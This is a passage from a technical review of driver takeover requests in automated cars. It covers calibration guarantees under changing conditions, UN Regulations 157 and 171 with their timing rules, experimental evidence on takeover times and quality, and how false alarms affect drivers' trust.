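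Unfamiliar conditions can break exchangeability too. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* compares two such changes, using simple forecasts that assume each road user keeps a constant velocity. Moving from Boston to Singapore barely affected the forecast errors, but calibrating on straight driving and testing on turns reduced coverage to 66.9%, against a target of 90%. A new city may affect a VLM more, because the streets and vehicles look different. Even in a familiar city, though, coverage can still fall if the car meets a maneuver that is missing from the calibration examples.

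A change in conditions can also make a system too cautious. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated forecasts on slow traffic and tested them on fast traffic, and coverage rose from about 90% to 99.8%. Fast vehicles tended to follow straighter paths, so the forecasts allowed for more error than necessary. A takeover alarm that was too cautious in the same way would issue needless takeover requests.

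Barber and colleagues calculated how much coverage such changes can cost. For independent cases, Angelopoulos and Bates give the result as

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢεᵢ.

Here εᵢ measures how much the conditions behind calibration example i differ from those behind the new case, on a scale from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight of that example. If every εᵢ is 0.05 and all examples have equal weight, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to about 80%, though actual coverage may be higher. Engineers can give less weight to examples from different conditions, but they never know the differences exactly, and lower weights leave them with less usable data.

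They can also recalibrate. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes* reports average coverage of 90.9% on pedestrian data after recalibrating in each of five new scenes. Recalibrating a takeover alarm would mean collecting new unsafe examples for each important change in conditions, such as snow or a different camera. *When Environments Shift* (2026) instead adds a safety margin for differences between generated and real data, but its evidence comes from a simulator.

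### An alarm in time for the driver

Even when exchangeability holds, a guarantee covers only the outcome that the calibration labels record. SLLCP's labels record collisions within 2.5 seconds, so a path that runs a red light without hitting anything counts as safe, as does one that passes a van at 50 km/h when nobody happens to be behind it.

The 2.5-second limit is a serious obstacle to a handover. At 50 km/h, the car covers 35 metres in that time, a quarter of the distance it would cover in a ten-second time budget. SLLCP counts a flagged frame as a success even if the collision is only half a second away. An alarm at 35 metres could still help an automatic braking system, but it would come too late for a driver who has to look up from a book.

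Engineers could recalibrate the alarm after labeling a frame as unsafe if a collision follows within ten seconds. The limit on missed dangers would then apply to those earlier frames. False alarms would probably increase, because the monitor would have to detect each danger from farther away.

The guarantee would still not cover the driver's response. If an alarm caught 90% of dangers early enough and drivers handled 80% of those successfully, handovers would avert only 72% of the dangers. To cover the whole process, researchers would have to calibrate on complete handovers, recording for each danger whether the request came and whether the driver prevented the collision. They would also need to account for how the alarm affects drivers' behavior. Someone who has received dozens of needless requests may respond differently from the drivers in the calibration data, which would violate exchangeability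 again.

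## What do the rules require of a takeover request, and which cars issue them?

The rules on what a car must do after raising an alarm depend on how regulators approved it. Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, the car drives and must issue a takeover request, or "transition demand", when it reaches its limits. Under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, the driver supervises throughout, and the car sounds alarms when the driver stops watching. A third regulation, on automated driving systems in general, was still a draft in October 2026.

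### When a lane keeping system must ask

Regulation 157, in the version that took effect in January 2023, allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes by itself during a minimal risk maneuver. The system has to recognize every situation in which it needs to hand over, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation when applying for approval. The timing of the request depends on the cause:

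- For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to wait, get no response and still stop before the event.
- For an unplanned event, such as road works, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, it must come as soon as the car detects the event.
- For a failure that keeps the system from meeting the regulation, it must come immediately on detection.

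The driver can also set off a request, for instance by unbuckling the seat belt or using the indicator.

The request begins with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. It must show a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Within four seconds, it must escalate and include a warning that the driver can feel. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts a minimal risk maneuver at least ten seconds after the request began. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It should stop where the risk is lowest, which may be in its own lane.

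The table shows how far a car travels from the start of the request if it keeps a constant speed for ten seconds and then brakes at that rate. The last row gives the distance at which the regulation requires the car's sensors to detect something ahead.

| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Latest escalation (4 seconds) | 67 m | 144 m |
| Earliest start of the minimal risk maneuver (10 seconds) | 167 m | 361 m |
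| Standstill | 201 m | 524 m |
| Minimum forward detection range | 46 m | 150 m |

The car must wait at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it starts to stop by itself, but this does not guarantee the driver ten seconds before a hazard. A motorway exit is on the map, so the car can issue the takeover request 524 metres ahead. But a car that first detects a blocked lane at the minimum detection range is 2.8 seconds away from it at 60 km/h and 4.2 seconds at 130 km/h.

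The regulation bases those ranges on the car's own braking at 5 metres per second squared. It also requires the car to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. A driver who responds in time may help, but the car's safety must not depend on the driver responding.

### When a collision is imminent

Regulation 157 defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, that includes any stationary obstacle in the lane less than about 130 metres ahead. The car must then carry out an emergency maneuver, braking as hard as necessary or, where appropriate, steering around the obstacle. It must show the driver a visual signal, but the emergency alone does not require a transition demand. Once the danger has passed, the system continues driving.

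The car may delay switching off automated driving until the risk of a collision has gone, and it may weaken or suppress driver input that would create such a risk. If a collision happens and traffic rules require a response, such as stopping, the car must respond and issue a transition demand.

The alarm that Marques and colleagues built checks for collisions within the next 2.5 seconds. Above 90 km/h, a car 2.5 seconds from a stationary obstacle can no longer avoid it by braking at 5 metres per second squared, so the regulation would already require an emergency maneuver by the time the alarm sounded.

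### Driving on while in doubt

After issuing a transition demand, the system must keep driving until the driver takes over or the minimal risk maneuver begins. It may slow down, but it may not stop the car unless the situation requires it, for example because something blocks the road.

If a VLA abstains and requests a takeover because it has low confidence in its plan, something must still drive the car, possibly for ten seconds or more. Either the same model continues, perhaps at a lower speed, or the manufacturer provides a second planner that can handle the situation for that long. Counterfactual VLA's 6.4-second plans would run out before the car could normally start to stop.

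The regulation lets the car start a minimal risk maneuver immediately after a severe failure of the vehicle or the system. But it describes a severe system failure as very improbable and associates it with essential components, such as an electronic control unit. A model's uncertainty about an unusual scene would probably not qualify, especially if such uncertainty arises several times a day.

Regulation 157 does not prescribe the software that decides when to request a takeover, and its examples of unplanned events are not a complete list. A manufacturer could therefore propose requesting a takeover when a VLA's confidence falls below a threshold. It would have to explain this trigger to the approval authority, though, and a drop in confidence is harder to check on a test track than the end of the lane markings.

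The picture of hands and a wheel may also come with explanatory text, so a car could tell the driver the model's stated reason for the request, such as that it cannot interpret the road works ahead. The regulation does not require an explanation or set a standard for whether it is true.

### Is anyone able to respond?

A request is useless if the driver is asleep, so Regulation 157 requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs of availability have each been detected in the last 30 seconds. Blinking, deliberate head movements and the use of a control reserved for the driver all count. If the car cannot confirm two signs, it must warn the driver at once, and it must issue a transition demand if the warning continues for 15 seconds. It must also issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second.

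If a driver fell asleep just after showing the required signs, a car that used the full intervals would take 45 seconds to issue a transition demand and at least another ten to begin stopping. At 130 km/h, it would cover almost two kilometres in that time. Manufacturers may use shorter intervals, but must justify the ones they choose.

Someone absorbed in an email also blinks and moves, so availability is weak evidence of attention. If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, the regulation allows the system to switch off only after confirming that the driver is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors or turning their head towards the driving task. A driver can also switch the system off without this check by holding the wheel and braking harder than the system does.

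After the system switches off, the car must not automatically enter another mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed, but it may fade out its steering support. Emergency braking must stay available.

### Driver assistance under Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) covers "driver control assistance systems" and has been in force since September 2024. These systems steer and control speed, but CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, says the driver remains fully responsible for monitoring the surroundings and the system, in line with Level 2.

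Under the original rules, the driver's hands must stay on the wheel. ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way for the roll out* adds that the system monitors whether the driver is looking at the road and triggers alarms after five seconds. Regulation 157 can accept signs of driver availability that are 30 seconds old because it lets the driver look away.

The division of work between driver and assistance system is changing in practice, if not in law. The road-safety organization ETSC, in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), reports that a UN working party endorsed rules in January 2026 that would let assistance systems start maneuvers such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not on other roads, including those in cities.

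An April 2026 proposal, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, would let systems omit requests to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. It also covers the repeatability of tests on algorithms that do not follow fixed rules. This matters for VLAs because many generate plans by a random process and may behave differently when an examiner repeats a test.

The parked-van case comes under Regulation 171, since Regulation 157 does not apply on streets open to pedestrians. A VLA approved only as driver assistance could ask the driver to take over beside the van, but the driver would be responsible for noticing the danger even without a request. Drivers may forget this responsibility more easily if the system overtakes by itself and rarely needs correcting.

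### The draft regulation on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes these rules, voted for a regulation on automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation also covers driverless vehicles, buses and trucks. UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force in about a month.

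In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that belong to the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object to the regulation, provisionally No. 185. It will enter into force in late January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than one fifth of them object.

The United States and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement, so Regulations 157 and 171 do not bind them. The UN prepared a parallel text for such countries, called a global technical regulation, which takes effect only in countries that write it into their own rules. UN News lists both countries among the supporters of the new framework, but that support alone does not give drivers there the ten-second wait or the availability checks of Regulation 157.

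Some of the vehicles the draft covers have no driver to hand over to. For those with a user, a set of amendments in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that the draft includes a criterion for whether the user is looking at the area relevant to driving.

Manufacturers may eventually be able to choose between the two sets of rules. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* would exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation 157 if it were already approved under the new regulation. The wait before a minimal risk maneuver would then depend on the new regulation's requirements for that system.

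The draft requires broader safety evidence than a list of passed tests. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their simulations and other tests are credible, and submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The vehicle must pose no unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

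*A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, examines a draft of the parallel text. Sidley found that the draft required, for example, that the system "shall not cause a collision", but set no objective, quantitative performance requirements and did not require a particular technology. A manufacturer could include a measured rate of missed dangers in its safety case, but the draft did not specify what that rate should be.

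### No limit on needless requests

Regulation 157 is much stricter about missed requests than about needless ones. The system must recognize all situations that call for a handover and must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. The manufacturer must also show that the system does not increase overall risk compared with manual driving. But neither the requirements for the system nor the test specifications limit how often it may interrupt the driver needlessly.

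The closest the regulation comes to limiting needless takeover requests is a general rule that a transition demand must not endanger anyone. Two cars could both comply even if one made a needless request once a month and the other several times an hour. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to avoid frequent needless requests, since few people would pay for a system that keeps calling them back. But when it is unclear whether a situation calls for a handover, the wording of the rules favors requesting one.

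The rules address needless braking more than needless takeover requests. On the test track, the car must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. On public roads, examiners look for sudden braking without cause. A similar test for takeover requests could use scenes that look unusual but that the system can handle.

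Examiners check planned and unplanned handovers. For tests on public roads, however, the regulation only recommends scenarios such as a work zone, the end of a motorway or an approaching emergency vehicle. If these do not occur, the manufacturer may supply documents instead.

The road test is also too short to measure rare errors. It can end after 16 hours if the car has met all the mandatory scenarios. Suppose the system misses no danger in that time and that misses occur independently at a constant rate. The upper limit of that rate, with 95% confidence, is

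−ln(0.05) / 16 = 0.19 per hour,

or about one missed danger every five hours. Evidence of a much lower rate has to come from elsewhere, such as the manufacturer's own tests and simulations, which the approval authority audits. Manufacturers must also monitor safety-relevant incidents once the cars are on the road.

Regulation 157 requires the cars to log the time of each takeover request, or "transition demand", and the reason for it, such as a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver. The log also records when the system was on, so investigators could calculate requests per hour. But the entry need not include camera images or the model's uncertainty, so a justified request before a fallen load and a needless one before a shadow could both be logged as an "unplanned event".

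The regulation does not require calibration either. A manufacturer has to explain its safety concept and, if the system continues to learn, document how it processes the data. The manufacturer does not have to show that plans the model gives 90% confidence are safe 90% of the time, or that safe plans get higher confidence than unsafe ones. An approval authority could ask for such evidence when it audits the safety concept, but the regulation sets no figure to judge it against.

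## How well do drivers take over when asked?

UN Regulation No. 157 requires a car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond to a takeover request, but the driver may still not understand the traffic situation by then. Most experiments measure takeover time, the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Fewer measure takeover quality, which is how safely and smoothly the person drives afterwards.

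### A fast response can be a poor takeover

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) describes a simulator drive in which a car approached motorway road works at 100 km/h. The takeover request came eight seconds before the car would have reached them. The driver responded very quickly, taking control by braking after about one second, some 190 metres before the road works. The driver continued straight for 100 metres, began to move into the right-hand lane, and collided with a car approaching from behind in that lane, 9.4 seconds after taking over.

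Such crashes were common in the experiment. The paper's figures imply that about 350 of the 41 participants' 1,312 takeovers, more than a quarter, ended in a collision. The task was hard because drivers had four to ten seconds' warning and had to find a gap in traffic, and in three of the four blocks they had been watching a video, playing a phone game or reading. The crash rate is therefore a poor guide to ordinary roads, but a prompt first response clearly did not guarantee a safe takeover.

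The time drivers need to get ready to steer is more predictable than the time they need to understand the scene. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites experiments in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet into position hardly changed between situations, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, separates looking at the road, understanding it, intending to intervene and being able to control the car, and notes that these develop at different rates. A driver who looks up when asked may be complying with the request without yet understanding the road.

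*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites several studies in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered too hard. Across the experiments reviewed, drivers took an average of 2.66 seconds to take over when they had to choose between braking and steering, but 3.43 seconds when they only had to keep the car in a straight lane. Drivers were probably faster at the harder task because it usually came with an urgent danger, so a short takeover time can be a sign of a dangerous situation.

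Takeover quality is also harder to compare between studies than takeover time. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) assessed 107 papers in full for inclusion in *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They rejected 21 for lacking an objective measure of quality and only seven for lacking a measure of time. The more recent review found 38 different indicators of takeover outcomes and no generally accepted standard, so two studies may disagree only because they measured different things.

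### What makes drivers faster or slower?

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

The researchers compared conditions within the same experiment, which isolates the effect of one change. They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages to adjust for other differences between experiments. The model estimates a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for its reference case, an urgent situation at Level 3 or above with an audible request and no other traffic to consider. The driver in this case is doing something visual, such as watching a film, without holding a device.

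| Change | Average effect within experiments | Effect in the statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| More time, or a less urgent situation | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Audible request instead of only a visual one | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Not included |
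| Older instead of younger drivers | No consistent effect | No significant effect |

The within-experiment figures for traffic and audible requests come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain than the others.

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast people can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with ten seconds may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking over, so a longer takeover time can accompany a better takeover.

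A handheld device slows people down mainly because they have to move their arms. In one experiment the researchers cite, the arm movement took longer than noticing and processing the request. In the model, holding a device multiplies the estimate by 1.26 and traffic multiplies it by 1.20, so together they raise 2.15 seconds to about 3.25.

Six experiments compared younger and older drivers, in some cases people of about 20 and 70, and found no consistent effect of age. Older people have slower reactions, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or becoming less absorbed in other activities. In one experiment cited in the later review, however, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger drivers.

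Practice makes the published averages look better than they should. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, and drivers were about one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. A driver who receives a first takeover request after months of uneventful driving has had no such practice.

### The slowest drivers

Takeover times are skewed, with many fairly quick responses and a long tail of slow ones, so the average doesn't show how long the drivers most likely to run out of time take. Zhang and colleagues also found a strong correlation (0.82) between the average takeover time and the spread (standard deviation). Conditions that slow the typical driver therefore tend to delay the slowest drivers even more.

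The older readers mentioned above took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, one in 20 would take longer than 7.8 seconds and one in 100 longer than 10.3. These estimates depend on the assumed distribution, and some drivers may have taken their time because the situation was not urgent. Even so, a time budget several times the average is not obviously excessive.

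Published average takeover times can be too optimistic because drivers who never respond have no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues warn that extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, may cause accidents, and that their analysis cannot establish a generally safe time budget.

### How much time is enough?

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, which covers 100 articles, divides the time budget into two parts:

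time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first deliberate input. The driver needs it to stabilize the car, complete the maneuver and, often, finish working out what is happening. Across ten experiments, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the time budgets the researchers recommended left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds.

In one of these experiments, with cars travelling at 60 km/h, drivers given time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took over in an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively. Increasing the budget from 3 to 15 seconds added about one second to the takeover time and about eleven seconds to the buffer that remained afterwards. The experimenters recommended a budget of 15 seconds.

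Recommendations for how long drivers need to take over depend on which time budgets the researchers tested. An experiment that compares four seconds with seven cannot support a recommendation of ten. The recommendations in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the experiments also differed in their drivers, traffic and definitions of a good outcome. Many studies use seven seconds, but an early study found that drivers given that long still understood the situation poorly.

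According to the review, outcomes improve as the time budget exceeds the takeover time, then get worse if the budget becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may, for instance, mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The review describes this inverted U only qualitatively and does not locate its peak.

It proposes adapting the time budget to the driver and the situation. The car would need to predict the driver's takeover time before making the request. Steering and pedal sensors are well tested for this purpose, but the evidence for eye-tracking cameras and heart-rate sensors is still developing. If the car detects a danger late, predicting that the driver will be slow to take over does not create more time, though the car can still slow down.

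### From simulators to real roads

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulators are well suited to showing what affects a takeover, because researchers can repeat the same danger for every participant and change one condition at a time. But participants know they cannot get hurt and may respond less urgently. Zhang and colleagues therefore trust the direction of the effects more than the exact takeover times.

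The review compares the meta-analysis with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The reported takeovers took an average of 1.14 seconds, compared with 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. Simulators may not explain the whole gap, since the drivers and situations could also differ.

On a test track, researchers can study drivers in a real moving car and still stage events, but without the unpredictability of public traffic. Feng cites a test-track study in which talking to a language model affected how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared. It is still unclear whether the conversation improved their takeovers.

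Studies in real traffic can show how people respond when the risk is genuine, although researchers cannot put participants in serious danger on public roads. Feng cites one by Pipkorn and colleagues, *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (2023), as evidence that drivers respond in a sequence of actions. This supports recording the whole sequence, from the first glance to stable driving, instead of one reaction time.

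#### What ADAS-TO recorded

Recording many ordinary drives can capture some of the dangers that researchers could not stage. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 15,659 clips from 327 drivers in cars of 22 brands. A device on the windscreen recorded the road ahead and the car's signals, including speed, steering and pedal use. The device ran openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, which either controlled the car or only observed while the manufacturer's system controlled it.

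The researchers' software counted a takeover whenever assistance had been on for at least a second and then stayed off for at least a second. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the takeover. Drivers braked first in 39.6% of clips, steered first in 25.3% and accelerated first in 13.5%. In another 7.9% they began with several actions at once, and in 13.7% the system switched off without a detected driver input.

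Most takeovers were uneventful. Many drivers took over because they were about to turn, change lanes or stop. Wang and colleagues wrote rules to separate such planned takeovers from those forced by a system limit or a danger, and had four experts check 500 clips. The rules agreed with the experts on 84% of the clips, but the experts judged 23% of the takeovers that the rules classified as forced to be planned.

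The researchers classified 285 clips, or 1.8%, as critical because the car was either less than three seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead at their current speeds or following it with a gap of less than 0.8 seconds. In 112 of these, only the second condition applied, so they show close following but not necessarily a near-crash. Both conditions require a vehicle ahead, and the researchers could calculate them for only 5,543 clips. A takeover to avoid a pedestrian on an otherwise empty street would not count as critical.

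Because the clips were chosen by the distance to another vehicle, traffic was also bound to dominate the apparent causes of the critical takeovers. A VLM classified the cause of each takeover using three images from the seconds before it, along with measurements of speed and distance. It attributed 78.2% to traffic (such as a slow or braking vehicle), 13.3% to road conditions (such as faded markings or construction) and 8.4% to surroundings (such as glare, darkness or a wet road).

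Wang and colleagues report that 59.3% of the critical clips contained a useful visual cue at least three seconds before the takeover, which they see as an opportunity for earlier warnings. But the VLM looked for these cues in clips already known to be critical. Red lights and brake lights also appear in many harmless scenes, and the researchers did not test how often the method would raise false alarms in them. A three-second warning would also leave a distracted driver little time to do more than respond.

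#### Why these takeovers are not answers to a request

Drivers who take over on their own initiative have usually already noticed a reason to do so, but a driver who is asked to take over may be looking elsewhere and not yet know what is wrong. Each clip in ADAS-TO is centered on the moment assistance switched off, not on a request, so the clips do not directly show how long drivers took to respond to one. The dataset also includes the text of alerts, which could help researchers find some requests, but Wang and colleagues do not report response times.

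The drivers also had to supervise their assistance systems, which corresponds to Level 2. In Zhang and colleagues' model, takeovers at Level 2 were about half a second faster than at Level 3 or above, after adjusting for other conditions. When a driver misses a danger and never intervenes, there is no takeover clip, so the collection cannot show how often supervision fails.

Ten drivers supplied 40.4% of the clips, while the median driver supplied 15 clips. Many participants came from online communities of people who use such devices, so they may know their systems better than the average car owner does.

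### A model of the driver's first seconds

Sun and colleagues wanted to predict, once a driver has taken over, whether the next few seconds will end in a collision. Their model is "boundedly rational", meaning that the simulated driver pursues sensible goals with limited perception and speed. They trained it by reinforcement learning to make progress without crashing, then gave it three human limitations:

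- **Noisy perception.** The simulated driver misjudges the distance to other vehicles. The typical error at distance r is min(√(σ₀² + (kr)²), σₘₐₓ), so it starts at σ₀ for nearby vehicles, grows with distance at a rate set by k, and never exceeds σₘₐₓ.
- **Aversion to looming objects.** People treat an object that rapidly grows in their view as a threat. The model subtracts c × tanh(1/τ) from the driver's reward when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead, where τ is the estimated time until it reaches that vehicle and c is the strength of the aversion. The penalty is more than four times as large at two seconds as at ten.
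- **Delayed action.** The car carries out each steering or pedal command up to two seconds after the simulated driver has chosen it.

These settings change during the takeover. The software keeps 20 guesses about them, simulates the last half second with each, and gives more weight to the guesses whose simulations best match what the car did. It then simulates the next three seconds and warns if it predicts a collision.

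Sun and colleagues tested the model on 200 of the takeovers that ended in a crash. The table shows how many it predicted in time.

| Method | At least 0.5 s before the crash | At least 1 s | At least 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with adapting human limitations | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Similar model without them | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Assuming constant speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

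The improvement is large, but every test case ended in a collision, so a program that always predicted a collision would have scored 100%. Without results for the roughly 960 takeovers that did not end in a collision, nobody can tell how often the model would interfere with a driver who was coping well.

The researchers also compared the model's settings with eye-tracking data. When the inferred perception noise was unusually high, the driver's gaze was usually abnormal at about the same time, with an average match rate above 75%. For looming aversion, the average was about 66%. Roughly half of the periods with abnormal gaze had no matching change in the perception settings.

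These match rates are hard to interpret because any overlap in time counted as a match and abnormal gaze was defined broadly. One measure alone, how widely the gaze was scattered, labeled 35% of moments abnormal before smoothing. Some matches would occur by chance, and Sun and colleagues do not report how many. All participants were aged 20 to 35, and the only scenario was a motorway with road works.

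In the crash described earlier, the model gave its first warning 6.8 seconds after the driver took control and 2.6 seconds before the impact. A car could use such a warning to brake or to discourage the lane change. It could not use the model to decide whether to request a takeover, because the model relies on data about how the person drives after taking over.

### The driver beside the parked van

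At 50 km/h, a car with a three-second budget is 42 metres from the van when the takeover request comes. If the driver responds after 2.07 seconds, the average for that budget in the experiment above, about 13 metres remain. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car would reach the van at about 29 km/h. A driver who took 3.25 seconds, the estimate for someone holding a device in traffic, would not touch the controls until after the car had reached the van.

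A driver given ten seconds' warning is 139 metres from the hazard when the takeover request comes. After an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, the driver has about 101 metres left. Even a driver who took 7.8 seconds would have 31 metres, enough to stop if they braked hard at once.

But those drivers would have to know that they should brake. In most takeover experiments, drivers can see the reason for the request, such as a blocked lane or a crashed car, but they could not see a pedestrian hidden by the van. A driver who took the wheel within two seconds and continued at 50 km/h would count as having taken over quickly, yet any pedestrian hidden there would be in as much danger as before.

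A message such as "someone may be behind the van" might help drivers take over. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers did not respond faster when the request indicated where a danger was, but they suggest that such requests could still improve awareness. In some of Sun and colleagues' trials, the request also included a warning about construction ahead and an instruction to watch for vehicles behind. The paper does not compare crash rates between those trials and the ones where the request was only "Please take over", so we can't tell from it whether the explanation helped.

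None of these experiments tested a request triggered by a VLA's uncertainty. Researchers could recreate the van scenario in a simulator, issue the request at different distances from the van, with and without an explanation, and have a pedestrian step out in only a few of the trials. The most useful measurement would be the car's speed when it reached the van, including in the trials where no pedestrian appeared.

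## What do frequent or needless requests do to the driver?

Driver overload occurs when a situation requires more attention than the driver can give in the time available. A takeover request can cause overload by itself, since the driver has to stop another activity, work out what is happening on the road and take the controls within seconds. Needless requests can also do harm without causing overload, because drivers may come to believe that the alarm means nothing.

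### Too much work and too little

Several effects can make a request hard to handle. The driver's workload may be too high when the request arrives, for example if they have to follow dense traffic and a spoken warning at once. The request may also interrupt another task, and a driver who stops halfway through an email may keep thinking about it. A sudden signal can startle the driver, and a gentler sound might reduce this brief bodily reaction even in the same traffic. Fatigue and underload build up before the request, while the driver has little to do.

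A slow response doesn't show which of these effects caused it, and the effects can add up. According to *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, tasks that compete for the same mental resources increase workload and make responses worse. For example, reading a message on the dashboard takes the driver's eyes off the road.

Having too little to do before a request makes it harder for drivers to respond, because they become less alert and stop keeping track of the traffic. When the request comes, they have to become alert again and work out what is happening on the road at the same time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) as evidence that fatigue reduces alertness in automated driving.

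Drivers can fail to take over even when they have been told to keep watching the road. TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) describes a test-track experiment with 36 people. After several uneventful laps, the car made a mistake without warning, such as crossing the line at a stop sign or drifting into the opposite lane. When people were busy with a tablet, 58% to 89% of takeovers failed, depending on the mistake. When they only had to watch, 24% to 61% still failed. The experiment did not compare either group with people driving manually, so underload may explain only part of the failures, and some of the mistakes may have been hard for anyone to correct.

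### Ignoring the alarm and ceasing to watch

People who hear repeated false alarms may respond less often or more slowly to the next one, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, describe a demonstration by Breznitz. He warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock in three minutes. They could weaken it by pressing a pedal, which cost them money. When he repeatedly gave the warning and then cancelled the shock, the volunteers became less likely to press the pedal, pressed it fewer times and waited longer before starting. A true alarm could restore much of the response.

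False alarms are common because designers usually try to miss as few dangers as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers therefore set thresholds so low that the slightest deviation triggers an alarm.

*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines compliance as a person's response to an alert and reliance as their response when there is no alert. A driver with low compliance hears the request and carries on reading, while a driver with high reliance stops looking at the road because no request has come. Needless requests mainly risk lowering compliance, while a long run without noticeable errors encourages reliance.

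*Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* (Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, 2002) found that false alarms lowered drivers' trust and slowed their braking, and that drivers recognized hazards later when no alarm came. *Imperfect vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers* reports a simulator experiment with 43 people. Distracted drivers responded to a less reliable system by leaving more room to the car ahead, but they relied too much on the warnings from more reliable versions and followed more closely.

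Level 3 systems are meant to be relied on, since the driver may look away until a request comes. Reducing needless requests could therefore increase drivers' trust and make the dangers the system still misses more serious. *Do you trust me?* cites earlier research in which drivers who trusted the automation more took longer to take over or did nothing.

### Experiments with false and missed requests

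Several experiments have compared these errors in automated driving. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) and *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust* (Chen and Liu, 2025) report simulator experiments. *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (DEKRA, 2024) reports a test-track experiment by the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA and TU Dresden. A hidden safety driver steered the car with a joystick while participants believed it was driving itself.

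| Experiment | People | Errors | After a false request | After a missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | 59 | 4 of 8 events | Trust 7.7 out of 10, against 8.0 without errors (not significant) | Trust 5.6 out of 10 |
| Chen and Liu | 60 | 1, 3 or 6 of 15 events | Next takeover 0.14 s faster (not significant) | Next takeover 0.41 s slower |
| DEKRA | 49 | One request, with or without a clear reason, then a silent failure | More time looking at the road and controls | Still more time looking at them |

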